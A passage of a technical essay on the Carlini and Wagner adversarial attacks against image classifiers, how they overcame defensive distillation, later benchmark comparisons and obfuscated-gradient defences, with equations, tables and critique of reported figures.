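and its minimum lies at $s = 3c$, as long as that is below 1. At $c = 0.1$, the cheapest choice is to go 30% of the way, for a total of 0.255. At $c = 0.2$, going all the way (0.5) beats staying put (0.6), but stopping at 60% costs only 0.42, and the network still gives the old label. Only from $c = 1/3$ upwards does the minimum lie at the point where the label changes. Beyond that value, raising $c$ further makes no difference in this simple model, because $f$ is flat once the target has won and only the distance is left to pay for.

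In a real network, if $c$ is very large, the first steps of gradient descent follow whichever direction lowers $f$ fastest and almost ignore the distance, so the search may settle on an adversarial example that is farther away than necessary. In the 2016 version of their paper, Carlini and Wagner ran one form of the attack with values of $c$ from 0.01 to 1,000,000. The attack rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 1. The distances were stable between 1 and 100 and increased above 100. In 70% of cases, the smallest $c$ that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best one found with any $c$, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

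The right value of $c$ differs from image to image, so the attack looks for it by binary search. It tries a smaller $c$ after a success and a larger one after a failure, and runs the optimiser in full each time. When Carlini and Wagner compared objectives, they used 20 steps of binary search with 10,000 iterations of gradient descent each, or 200,000 iterations per image. PGD with 20 steps computes 20 gradients per image.

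### Why cross-entropy did badly

Earlier attacks mostly used cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a label. Carlini and Wagner tested it against six other objectives. The 2016 version of the comparison covers untargeted attacks on 1,000 random instances, with three ways of keeping pixel values in their legal range. The results for three of the objectives, as mean L2 distance with the success rate in brackets, were:

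| Objective | Change of variables | Clipping inside the objective | Clipping after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.03 (100%) | 1.71 (100%) | 1.75 (100%) |
| Gap between probabilities | 1.34 (78%) | 1.18 (79%) | 1.14 (79%) |
| Gap between logits | 1.11 (100%) | 1.16 (100%) | 1.27 (100%) |

The attack always succeeded with cross-entropy, but its changes were up to 1.8 times as large as with the logit gap. With the probability gap, it failed on more than a fifth of the images, but the examples it did find were close to the original images.

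A calculation with two classes shows what goes wrong. Let $m$ be the lead of the correct class's logit over the other one. An untargeted attack with cross-entropy tries to lower the logarithm of the correct class's probability, $-\log(1+e^{-m})$. The slope of this quantity with respect to $m$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

With cross-entropy, no fixed $c$ suits both the clean image and the boundary between the classes, because the slope changes too much between them. If the network is confident and $m = 10$ at the clean image, the slope is about 0.000045. It rises to 0.0067 at $m = 5$ and 0.5 at the boundary, where $m = 0$. The logit gap has a slope of 1 all the way to the boundary. To match it at the clean image, cross-entropy needs a $c$ about 22,000 times as large. But with that $c$, the weighted slope at the boundary is about 11,000 times what it was at the clean image, so the distance term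 hardly counts there.

Cross-entropy also keeps rewarding the attack after the label has changed, because the slope approaches 1 on the far side of the boundary and the logarithm has no lower limit. Carlini and Wagner explain that when the correct class's probability is already small, the search can still lower the objective a great deal by moving much farther from the original image. The search then ends with examples that the network misclassifies very strongly but that are far from the original. The logit gap avoids this because it has a floor at zero.

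The remaining four objectives fit this explanation. One used the negative logarithm of the total probability of the wrong classes. With two classes, its slope is close to 1 while the network is confident and shrinks after the boundary, much like the logit gap's. With the change of variables, it reached the same mean distance as the logit gap, 1.11. A smoothed version of the logit gap reached 1.13. The other two worked directly with probabilities and failed on between a quarter and a half of the images, probably because probabilities hardly change when a network is very confident, as in the earlier failures. So the logit gap does better because its slope is steady up to the boundary and zero beyond it, and an objective can have nearly the same shape without using logits explicitly.

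Because the attack uses the logits, a researcher has to give it the network without the final softmax step, as Carlini (2016) asks in the instructions published with the code. This is easy to get wrong. Carlini's *l0_attack.py* (2016) stops with an error if the network's outputs all lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, since they are then almost certainly probabilities.

### Legal pixel values and the optimiser

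Every pixel of the altered image has to stay between 0 and 1. One method is to clip the values after each step, as PGD does, but this works less well with optimisers that carry information over from earlier steps, such as those with momentum, because clipping changes the image in a way that their updates don't account for. Another method lets the stored values leave the range and clips them only when computing the objective. A pixel whose stored value has drifted far above 1 can then get stuck there, even if a darker pixel would be better, because small changes to the stored value don't affect the clipped image and the gradient is therefore zero.

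Carlini and Wagner avoid limits altogether by searching over a new variable $w$ that can take any value:

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w_i) + 1\right)$$

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1. A pixel value of 0.9, for example, corresponds to $w_i \approx 1.10$. Raising $w_i$ by 1 brings the pixel to about 0.985, and raising it again brings it closer to 1 but never past it. With this substitution, the L2 attack minimises

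$$\left\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x\right\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\right)$$

over $w$, with no constraints left. A pixel that is exactly black or white would need an infinite $w$. In the published L0 program, Carlini gets around this by shrinking the pixel values very slightly towards mid-grey before converting them.

In the table above, how the attack handles the pixel range seems to matter less than which objective it uses. For the logit gap, the mean distance was 1.11 with the change of variables and 14% more, 1.27, with clipping after each step. For cross-entropy, the change of variables did worst of the three methods. Its practical benefit is that the attack can use any standard optimiser.

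Carlini and Wagner chose the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each variable according to recent gradients. They also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. All three found equally good adversarial examples, but Adam found them almost ten times faster. In 92% of cases, Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 iterations, so the 10,000 iterations used in the comparison were generous.

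Gradient descent can still settle in a local minimum, where every small move makes the result worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. The L2 attack therefore runs from several random starting points. It picks them from a ball centered on the original image, with a radius equal to the distance of the closest adversarial example found so far, because any example outside that ball would be farther away. In the 2016 experiments, these restarts cut the average distance by 12%. Single runs were therefore often missing the closest example, and several runs may miss it too.

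The attack's last step rounds the image to whole brightness steps, then repairs it if the label changes back. Rounding mostly didn't matter in earlier work because the changes were larger. The fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.1, for example, moves each pixel by about 25 brightness steps, so rounding by half a step rarely matters. The attack's average L2 distance on CIFAR-10 for a random target was much smaller, at 0.33, which is about 1.5 steps per colour value if spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values.

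### Confidence

With κ = 0, going past the point where the target's logit equals the highest other logit doesn't lower the objective. Stopping there gives the shortest distance, but the resulting example is at the edge of the target class. Setting κ to 20 lowers the minimum of $f$ to −20, so the objective keeps falling until the target's logit leads by 20. The network then gives the target a probability about 485 million times that of the next most likely class.

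Raising the confidence κ produces adversarial examples that are more strongly misclassified but farther from the original input, according to the documentation in *l2 attack*, an adapted copy of Carlini and Wagner's program. Distances measured with a high κ are therefore poor estimates of the minimum adversarial distance, and Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for their own measurements.

High confidence is useful when the attacker makes adversarial examples on one network and submits them to another. An example that barely fools the first network may not fool the second, whose class boundaries lie in slightly different places. To test this, Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in two and trained a network on each half. They attacked the first network with κ between 0 and 40 and submitted the resulting examples to the second. The share that also fooled the second network rose linearly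 with κ up to about 20, then levelled off near 100%.

Carlini and Wagner recommend testing any defence with transferred adversarial examples as well as a direct attack. A researcher makes high-confidence examples on an undefended network and checks whether the defended network also misclassifies them. The test needs no gradients from the defended network, so it can reveal adversarial examples even if the defence makes those gradients useless.

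### Changing as few pixels as possible

The L0 distance counts changed pixels, so it moves in whole numbers and has no useful gradient. The L0 attack gets around this by calling the L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels:

1. At first, the attack may change every pixel.
2. It runs the L2 attack using only the pixels it may still change.
3. If this succeeds, the attack works out how much each pixel contributed, freezes the least useful one at its original value and returns to step 2.
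4. If the L2 attack fails, the last successful example is the result.

The contribution of a pixel is its change $\delta_i$ multiplied by $g_i$, the gradient of $f$ at that pixel. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 where the gradient is 0.1, and another has changed by 0.1 where the gradient is 2. In absolute size, their contributions are 0.05 and 0.2. The attack freezes the first pixel at its original value, although it changed five times as much, because restoring it undoes less of the progress towards the target. A simpler rule, freezing the pixel with the smallest change, led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

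The best-known earlier L0 attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), works in the opposite direction, starting with no pixels and adding the ones that seem most promising. Carlini and Wagner argue that removing pixels is better because their attack can measure what each pixel does in an adversarial example that already works, while JSMA can only estimate which pixels will become useful. Neither procedure guarantees the smallest possible set. The L0 attack never unfreezes a pixel, so it can't correct an early mistake.

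Two shortcuts speed up the repeated searches. Each round starts from the previous round's solution, which is usually close to the new one. The attack also starts with a very small value of $c$ and doubles it after each failure, instead of running a binary search. Carlini's published program starts at 0.001 and gives up above two million. Unlike the attack in the paper, the program stops each L2 search at the first image that works and freezes several pixels per round, which saves time. It freezes at most 0.3 times the square root of the number of pixels still changed, so at most six when 400 are changed.

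### Keeping the largest change small

The L∞ distance causes a different problem because it depends only on the largest change to any pixel value. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.5 and 0.499. The gradient of the distance acts only on the first. The next step might lower the first change to 0.498 and raise the second to 0.501, because raising the second helps to change the label. The second change is now the largest, so the following step lowers it and may raise the first again. Carlini and Wagner found that ordinary gradient descent moved back and forth between such states and made very little progress.

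Their solution was to penalise every change above a threshold τ at once:

$$\min_\delta\ c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\ 0)$$

The threshold τ starts at 1, the largest change possible. After each round, if all the changes are below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs again from the current solution. It stops when it can no longer keep every change below τ. If τ is 0.45, the changes to the two pixels above both exceed it, so the gradient pushes both down together.

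The method lowers its threshold by 10% at a time, which limits how precisely it can find the minimum. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.013, the average distance the method reached on CIFAR-10 for a random target, takes about 41 steps. As in the L0 attack, $c$ starts low and doubles until the search succeeds.

### Results on undefended networks

In the 2017 version of the paper, Carlini and Wagner tested the attacks on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained small networks and used the first 1,000 test images. For ImageNet, they used the published Inception v3 network and images it classified correctly.

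They counted an attack as successful if it produced the target label, *no matter how large the change was*. Their attacks succeeded on every image. Without a budget, that 100% reveals little about the networks, but it does show that the search never broke down, which several earlier attacks did. The distances carry the rest of the evidence:

| Attack | Distance | MNIST, easiest target | MNIST, random target | MNIST, hardest target | CIFAR-10, easiest target | CIFAR-10, random target | CIFAR-10, hardest target |
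|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA on logits | L0 | 20 | 56 | 180 (98%) | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA on probabilities | L0 | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |
| Carlini and Wagner | L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | L2 | 2.11 | – | – | 0.85 | – | – |
| Carlini and Wagner | L∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
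| Fast gradient sign | L∞ | 0.22 | 0.26 (42%) | none (0%) | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |
| Iterative gradient sign | L∞ | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

Each entry is the mean distance over successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary. It is untargeted, so it has results only for the easiest target. For the two gradient sign attacks, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image, which makes the comparison fairer than using a fixed ε.

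The paper reports L0 and L2 distances 2 to 10 times smaller than those of the best earlier attacks, which slightly overstates the improvement. Compared with the better of the earlier attacks in each column, the distances are between 1.6 times smaller (L2 on MNIST) and about 6 times smaller (L0 on CIFAR-10 with the hardest target). The only tenfold improvement is over the weaker version of JSMA, which changed 240 pixels where the new attack changed 24. The 2016 version of the paper has another, for L2 on CIFAR-10, where the distance was 3.13 for the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues and 0.31 for the new attack.

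The new attack's gains are much smaller for L∞, and in one case it did worse than iterative gradient sign. With the easiest target on CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign found adversarial examples at a mean distance of 0.0078, or two brightness steps, compared with 0.0092 for the new attack. Both attacks succeeded on every image, so the difference doesn't come from averaging over different images. The coarse steps in τ may explain some of the gap, but 0.0092 is 18% larger, so they may not explain all of it. Averaging the distance to the closer of the two attacks' examples for each image would give a tighter bound than either mean.

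These means also give an upper bound on robust accuracy at a fixed budget ε. Distances cannot be negative, so the share of images with a distance above ε is at most the mean divided by ε. For the CIFAR-10 network and a budget of 8/255, the new attack's mean gives 0.0092 / 0.0314, so the network's true robust accuracy on those images is at most about 29%. Iterative gradient sign's lower mean reduces the bound to 25%. The true figure is probably much lower, because the bound allows for the most favourable spread of distances with the same mean.

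On ImageNet the attacks did better relative to earlier ones. The untargeted L2 attack reached a mean distance of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. JSMA could not run because it searches over pairs of pixel values, and each step on an Inception v3 image would take about $2^{36}$ operations. On average, the new L0 attack changed 48 of an image's 89,401 pixels (about 0.05%) to get any wrong label, 410 (about 0.5%) to get a random target and 5,200 (about 6%) to get the hardest of the targets tried.

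Carlini and Wagner write that their L∞ attack can give an ImageNet picture any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes its brightness by one step. Their averages support this for untargeted attacks, where the mean change is 0.004, or 1/255. The mean is 0.006, about one and a half steps, for a random target and 0.01, about two and a half steps, for the hardest targets, so many targeted attacks must have needed more than one step. Even a change of two or three steps in 255 is very hard to see.

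Carlini and Wagner also started from a completely black image and looked for the smallest change that would make the MNIST network classify it as each digit. An earlier experiment with JSMA had done this for L0, and a person could clearly recognise the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5 in the results. With the new attacks, none of the digits was recognisable. The earlier images had suggested that an image had to look something like a 3 for the network to classify it as one, but the resemblance came from the weakness of the earlier attack.

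### Cost, settings and later comparisons

Finding the smaller distances takes more computing time. Carlini and Wagner estimate that their L2 and L∞ attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign. They don't give exact times because some of their programs processed hundreds of images at once and others didn't. No attack took more than a few minutes per image. An attacker altering one picture can easily wait that long, but the time adds up for a researcher with 10,000.

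Users can make the attack faster but weaker by changing its settings. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri et al., 2016) lists the main settings of the L2 attack as the confidence, the step size, the number of binary search steps, the number of iterations in each step and the initial value of $c$. It also mentions that fixing $c$ makes the binary search unnecessary. If a paper reports testing against Carlini and Wagner without giving the settings, readers therefore can't tell how tight the resulting bound is.

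For several years, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack was the standard method for finding small changes. Rony (2019), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*, still called it the state of the art for L2, but objected that it took too many iterations to be practical for adversarial training. That paper proposed a faster attack, DDN, which has since outperformed Carlini and Wagner's in at least one large comparison.

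That comparison comes from *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. *AttackBench* scored each attack by how close its curve of robust accuracy against ε came to the best curve that all the attacks together could produce, with 100% for a perfect match. DDN came first for L2 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the Carlini and Wagner attack was not in the top five on either. Its L∞ version was among the five worst on CIFAR-10, scoring 62.5% while the leading attack scored 97.6%. Even with no limit on the distance, it succeeded on only 86.2% of images.

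These rankings measure what an attack can do quickly. The 2016 comparison of objective functions used 200,000 iterations per image, each with one forward and one backward pass. That is 400,000 passes, or 200 times the AttackBench limit. To stay within the limit, Cinà and colleagues had to shorten both the search for $c$ and the runs inside it. Some library versions were at a further disadvantage because they computed the gradients of the two logits separately, which took two backward passes per iteration. The results are a good reason to choose a newer attack when time is short. They don't show how close the original attack gets to the minimum distance when it runs for as long as Carlini and Wagner intended. Researchers have examined that by comparing the distances it finds with provable minimum distances.

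Later attacks have kept Carlini and Wagner's objective more often than their optimizer. Few of the top attacks in AttackBench use Adam. Nearly all of them rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the size of the step, and they shorten their steps as the search goes on. *Evaluating the Evaluators* lists the objective, the difference of logits, among the popular choices in 2025, along with a rescaled version that later attacks adopted. Cinà and colleagues found two implementations of the same attack, APGD, that scored 95.9% and 36.2% for L2 on ImageNet. The better one used the rescaled logit difference and the worse one used cross-entropy. The two programs may differ in other ways, but the result agrees with what Carlini and Wagner found eight years earlier.

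## How attack success on defensive distillation went from 0.5% to 100%

Carlini and Wagner built their attacks to test defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks hard to fool. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that the method cut the success rate of an existing attack on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%, with little effect on clean accuracy. By 2017, Carlini and Wagner had reached 100% on networks they trained the same way. The two figures come from different attacks under different rules, but a rounding problem in the first evaluation accounts for most of the gap.

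### Training on soft labels

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a smaller one. The small network learns from the large network's probabilities, which hold more information than the labels alone. For a handwritten 7 that resembles a 1, the large network might give 60% to "7" and 40% to "1".

Defensive distillation keeps both networks the same size. It also changes the softmax by dividing every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature:

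$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Logits of 5, 3 and 0 give roughly 88%, 12% and under 1% at $T = 1$, but 37%, 34% and 29% at $T = 20$. The method has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at temperature $T$.
2. Run this network on the training images, still at temperature $T$, and record its probabilities as "soft labels".
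3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at temperature $T$.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

Papernot and colleagues expected this to make the network less sensitive to small changes in the image. Their argument starts from the derivative of a class probability with respect to one pixel $x_j$. If $g_l$ stands for the derivative of logit $z_l$ with respect to the same pixel, then

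$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{F_i}{T}\left(g_i - \sum_l F_l\, g_l\right)$$

If the logits stay fixed, raising $T$ shrinks this derivative. The team believed the trained weights would preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but described this as an intuition that needed further analysis.

### The original scores

The team took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to turn each image into all nine wrong classes, which makes 900 attempts per network. They used JSMA, the attack that changes a few pixels strongly, and stopped it after 112 changed values because they considered larger changes detectable. On MNIST, that cap is 14% of the image. The success rates fell steeply as the temperature rose:

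| Distillation temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At a distillation temperature of $T = 100$, the attack succeeded on about four of its 900 targets on MNIST. The defence also seemed to do little harm to clean accuracy, which never dropped by more than about 1.4%.

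Two further measurements seemed to confirm the result. On the CIFAR-10 test set, the average gradient was smaller than $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of 10,000 images after distillation at $T = 100$, compared with 8 images without it. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had become smooth around each image. They also estimated that fooling the MNIST network required changing 13.79% of the pixels at $T = 20$, up from 1.55%. But 13.79% is 108 pixels, just under the cap of 112, so this average probably reflects mostly the limit at which the attack stopped.

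The team acknowledged that other attacks might work better and asked for more tests. They also argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were already close to optimal against any network and it was unclear how an attacker could adapt them. But JSMA was not close to optimal. To make undefended MNIST networks output a randomly chosen target class, it had to change nearly three times as many pixels as Carlini and Wagner's later attack.

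Defensive distillation soon seemed to withstand a second attack as well. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) ran the fast gradient sign method on all 10,000 MNIST test images with a budget of ε = 0.3. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of the images against the undistilled network and on less than 1.5% against the network distilled at temperature $T = 100$.

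### Why the gradients vanished

The argument about the derivative assumes fixed logits, but training changes them. Carlini and Wagner point out that training pushes the correct class's probability towards 1 and the others towards 0. When the softmax divides the logits by $T$, the network must make its logits $T$ times larger to get the same probabilities. After training, the classifier runs at temperature 1, so these large logits enter the softmax undivided. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary MNIST network and 482 on one distilled at $T = 100$, an 83-fold increase that is close to the predicted factor of 100.

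A case with two classes shows the effect on the gradient. If the winning class has probability $p$, the slope of $p$ with respect to its lead in logits is $p(1-p)$. For a lead of 2, this is about 0.1. Multiplying the logits by 100 raises the lead to 200, and the slope drops to about $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the slope as exactly zero. An attack that follows this gradient then has no information about which pixels to change, so it stops and is counted as a failure.

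Larger logits don't by themselves make the network more robust. The label depends only on which logit is highest, so multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change it. Every adversarial example for the original network would still work, at the same distance from the clean image.

### Getting the old attacks to work again

If oversized logits are the problem, an attacker can shrink them again. Carlini and Wagner suggest attacking a modified copy of the network,

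$$F'(x) = \text{softmax}(Z(x)/T)$$

where $Z(x)$ stands for the logits. The copy gives every image the same label as the distilled network, so anything that fools one fools the other, but its gradients no longer round to zero. With this change, the optimisation method that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 can make progress again. Replacing its cross-entropy objective with the gap between logits also works.

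The cross-entropy gradient for a *targeted* attack does not have to vanish. The slope of $\log F_t$ with respect to the target's logit is $(1 - F_t)/T$, which at $T = 1$ is almost exactly 1 when the network is confident of another class. The gradient vanishes only if the program rounds the target's probability to zero before taking the logarithm. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) also reports that attacks simpler and older than Carlini and Wagner's get past distillation, and describes the defence as inherently unable to stop targeted attacks.

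JSMA has two versions. Papernot and colleagues had used the one based on probabilities, which fails because of the rounding. The version based on logits avoids the rounding but also fails on distilled networks, because it changes a pair of pixels only if this raises the target's logit and lowers the sum of all the other logits. Suppose a change raises the target's logit by 10 but also raises another class's logit from −100 to −85. The attack rejects the change, even though that class still has practically no chance of being predicted.

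Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation magnifies this flaw by making the logits larger. That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying all the logits by 100 would also multiply both of the attack's quantities by 100, and the attack would select the same pixels. The logits of a distilled network must also change with the image in a different pattern.

In July 2016, before publishing their new attacks, Carlini and Wagner repaired JSMA in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). They divided the logits by $T$, used the gradients of the resulting probabilities, and scored pixels by a difference instead of a product. On an MNIST network distilled at $T = 100$, the repaired attack succeeded 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average. It succeeded only 86% of the time on an ordinary network, though they caution that they had tuned it for distilled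 ones. The 96.4% is the fairest figure to compare with the original 0.45%, because the dataset, network design and 112-pixel limit are the same.

The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient should work as well as a large one unless it rounds to zero. Dividing the logits by $T$ should therefore have restored the attack, but Carlini and Wagner found that distillation still stopped it and wrote that they could not explain why.

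Papernot, McDaniel and others give part of the answer in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They trained an ordinary network, the substitute, to imitate a distilled network's labels, then ran the fast gradient sign method on the substitute. The resulting images also fooled the distilled networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. So the distilled networks did have adversarial examples of the kind this method produces, but the method didn't find them using those networks' own gradients. They suggest that distillation reduces the gradients close to the training images. That explains why the gradients are small, but not why their signs are still misleading after the division.

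### The new attacks on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner trained their own distilled networks at $T = 100$ for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their three attacks reached the target label on every image. The mean distances for a random target were:

| Distance | Dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | MNIST | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| L0 | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
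| L2 | MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| L∞ | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value". This fits the MNIST results, but on CIFAR-10 the attacks needed changes nearly twice as large under two of the three distances. For the easiest CIFAR-10 target, the paper prints an L∞ distance of 0.002 on the distilled network, which would be smaller than on the undistilled one. This is probably a misprint, since 0.002 is only half a brightness step and the attacks round to whole steps.

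The larger distances may mean that distillation made the CIFAR-10 network somewhat more robust, or that the attack searched less well on the distilled network, since each distance is only an upper bound on the minimum adversarial distance. The comparison also uses only one network of each kind, and two networks can differ because of randomness in training. Even if the whole increase is real, the protection is small. An L∞ change of 0.023 is about six brightness steps out of 255, less than the 8/255 that became a standard limit on perturbations for CIFAR-10.

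The 100% success rate was measured with no limit on distance and the original 0.45% with a limit of 112 changed pixels, so the two are not directly comparable. The mean distances allow a rough comparison. On the distilled MNIST network, the new L0 attack changed 19 pixels on average to reach a random target. At most 19/112, or 17%, of the attempts could therefore have needed more than 112 pixels, and at least 83% stayed within the original limit. Similarly, the mean L∞ distance to the easiest target was 0.14, so at least 53% of the images had an adversarial example within ε = 0.3, whereas the fast gradient sign method had found one for less than 1.5%.

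Carlini and Wagner also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST. With JSMA, success fell just as steeply as the temperature rose from 1 to 100. With their own L2 attack, the mean distance to the adversarial examples was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). Higher temperatures made JSMA fail more often without moving the adversarial examples farther away. They report this check only for MNIST, so it doesn't explain the larger distances on CIFAR-10.

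*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) later tested distillation with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's final label and no gradients. It also found that distillation does not significantly increase robustness.

### Transferring examples from an ordinary network

Carlini and Wagner broke distillation a second way, without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and submitted them to a distilled one. To help the examples transfer, they raised the confidence parameter κ.

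When the second network was distilled at $T = 100$, the transfer rate reached 100% only at κ = 40, compared with about 20 between two ordinary networks. Distillation made transfer harder, but an attacker could overcome this by using higher-confidence examples. The test shows that the distilled network shares weaknesses with an ordinary one. However, higher confidence also means larger changes to the input, so the 100% is not a success rate for any particular limit on the size of the change.

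### The reply from distillation's authors

Papernot and McDaniel dated their fast gradient sign results 19 July 2016. Their report doesn't mention Carlini and Wagner's first attack, which appeared the same month. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (November 2016), a survey they wrote with others, warns more broadly that a defence that disrupts the search for adversarial examples without correcting the network's mistakes can be attacked through a substitute network.

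Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, then accepted that attackers could evade the original method. They explained that adversarial examples transfer from undefended networks and that distillation causes gradient masking, meaning that it ruins the gradients that attacks rely on without reducing the network's errors.

Their new version drops the high temperature and trains both networks at $T = 1$. The first network processes each training image 20 times while randomly switching off some of its units, and the spread of the resulting logits measures its uncertainty. The second network has an extra "outlier" class for suspicious inputs. Its training labels divide the probability between the correct class and the outlier class:

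$$k_{\text{correct}} = 1 - 0.9\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad k_{\text{outlier}} = 0.9\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

Here $\sigma(x)$ is the uncertainty for image $x$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest uncertainty in the training set. An image with half the maximum uncertainty gets 55% for its correct class and 45% for "outlier". An extra term in the training loss is meant to protect against very small changes.

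On clean MNIST images, the defended network was 97.28% accurate, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network. The defence counts as successful if the network either recovers the right label or flags the image as an outlier. By that standard, it succeeded on a large share of the fast gradient and JSMA examples with an L2 distance below 4. An optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's work could still evade it at some settings. Papernot and McDaniel also attacked it through substitute networks, both defended and undefended. The error rates were similar to those from the direct attacks, which they took as a sign that gradient masking was less likely. They called the evaluation preliminary, but it was better than the one in 2015 because it tested for both weaknesses that had broken the original defence.

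### What a defence now had to show

After first breaking defensive distillation, Carlini and Wagner argued that researchers who propose a defence should find out why existing attacks fail on it and look for a reason those attacks can't be adapted. Existing attacks turned out to have failed on distillation for a superficial reason. In their later paper, Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to evaluate defences with both a strong direct attack and a transfer test.

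Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, recalls that the first conference he and Wagner submitted the paper to rejected it. Reviewers found "no real insights" in it, and one recommended a machine learning venue instead. Five years after publication, it was the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a computer security conference.

Its advice gradually became part of the standard guidance. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini refers to it when explaining how to run adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. He also warns that a defence scoring 90% against fixed attacks is not 80 points better than one scoring 10% against adaptive attacks. He calls this the most common comparison in the literature. Practice changed more slowly than the recommendations. The 2019 guidelines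 by Carlini and colleagues, including Papernot, still report that other researchers quickly refute most papers proposing defences.

Looking back, Carlini thinks the most important thing the paper got right was to base attacks on gradient descent, when researchers were designing elaborate heuristics that were hard to adapt to defended networks. He regrets making the attack so complicated. By his estimate, the optimiser, the long searches and the change of variables each improved it by only about 5%, and he prefers PGD because it is simpler. Against distillation, though, PGD with the usual untargeted cross-entropy loss would often have had the same zero gradients as the older attacks, so it too would have needed the logit gap or the division by $T$.

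## Why attacks fail on networks that still have adversarial examples

Defensive distillation was an early defence that stopped attacks without removing the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine newer defences from ICLR 2018 papers that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attack. The team broke six of these fully and one partly, within each paper's own threat model.

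| Defence | Data and L∞ budget | Robust accuracy claimed | Robust accuracy re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |
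| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 45.8% | 47% |

The 32.8% covers only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. A "fully" broken defence can also keep some accuracy. Thermometer encoding still has 30% accuracy in the second row, probably because of the adversarial training, which gives 47% without the encoding.

Gradient masking is the general term for gradients that don't help an attack even though adversarial examples exist. Sometimes training produces these misleading gradients. Athalye and his co-authors call them obfuscated gradients when the defence's design makes them unavoidable, and they distinguish three kinds: shattered, random, and vanishing or exploding. Attacks also fail when they optimise the wrong objective or stop too early, even if the gradients are good.

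### Undefined and shattered gradients

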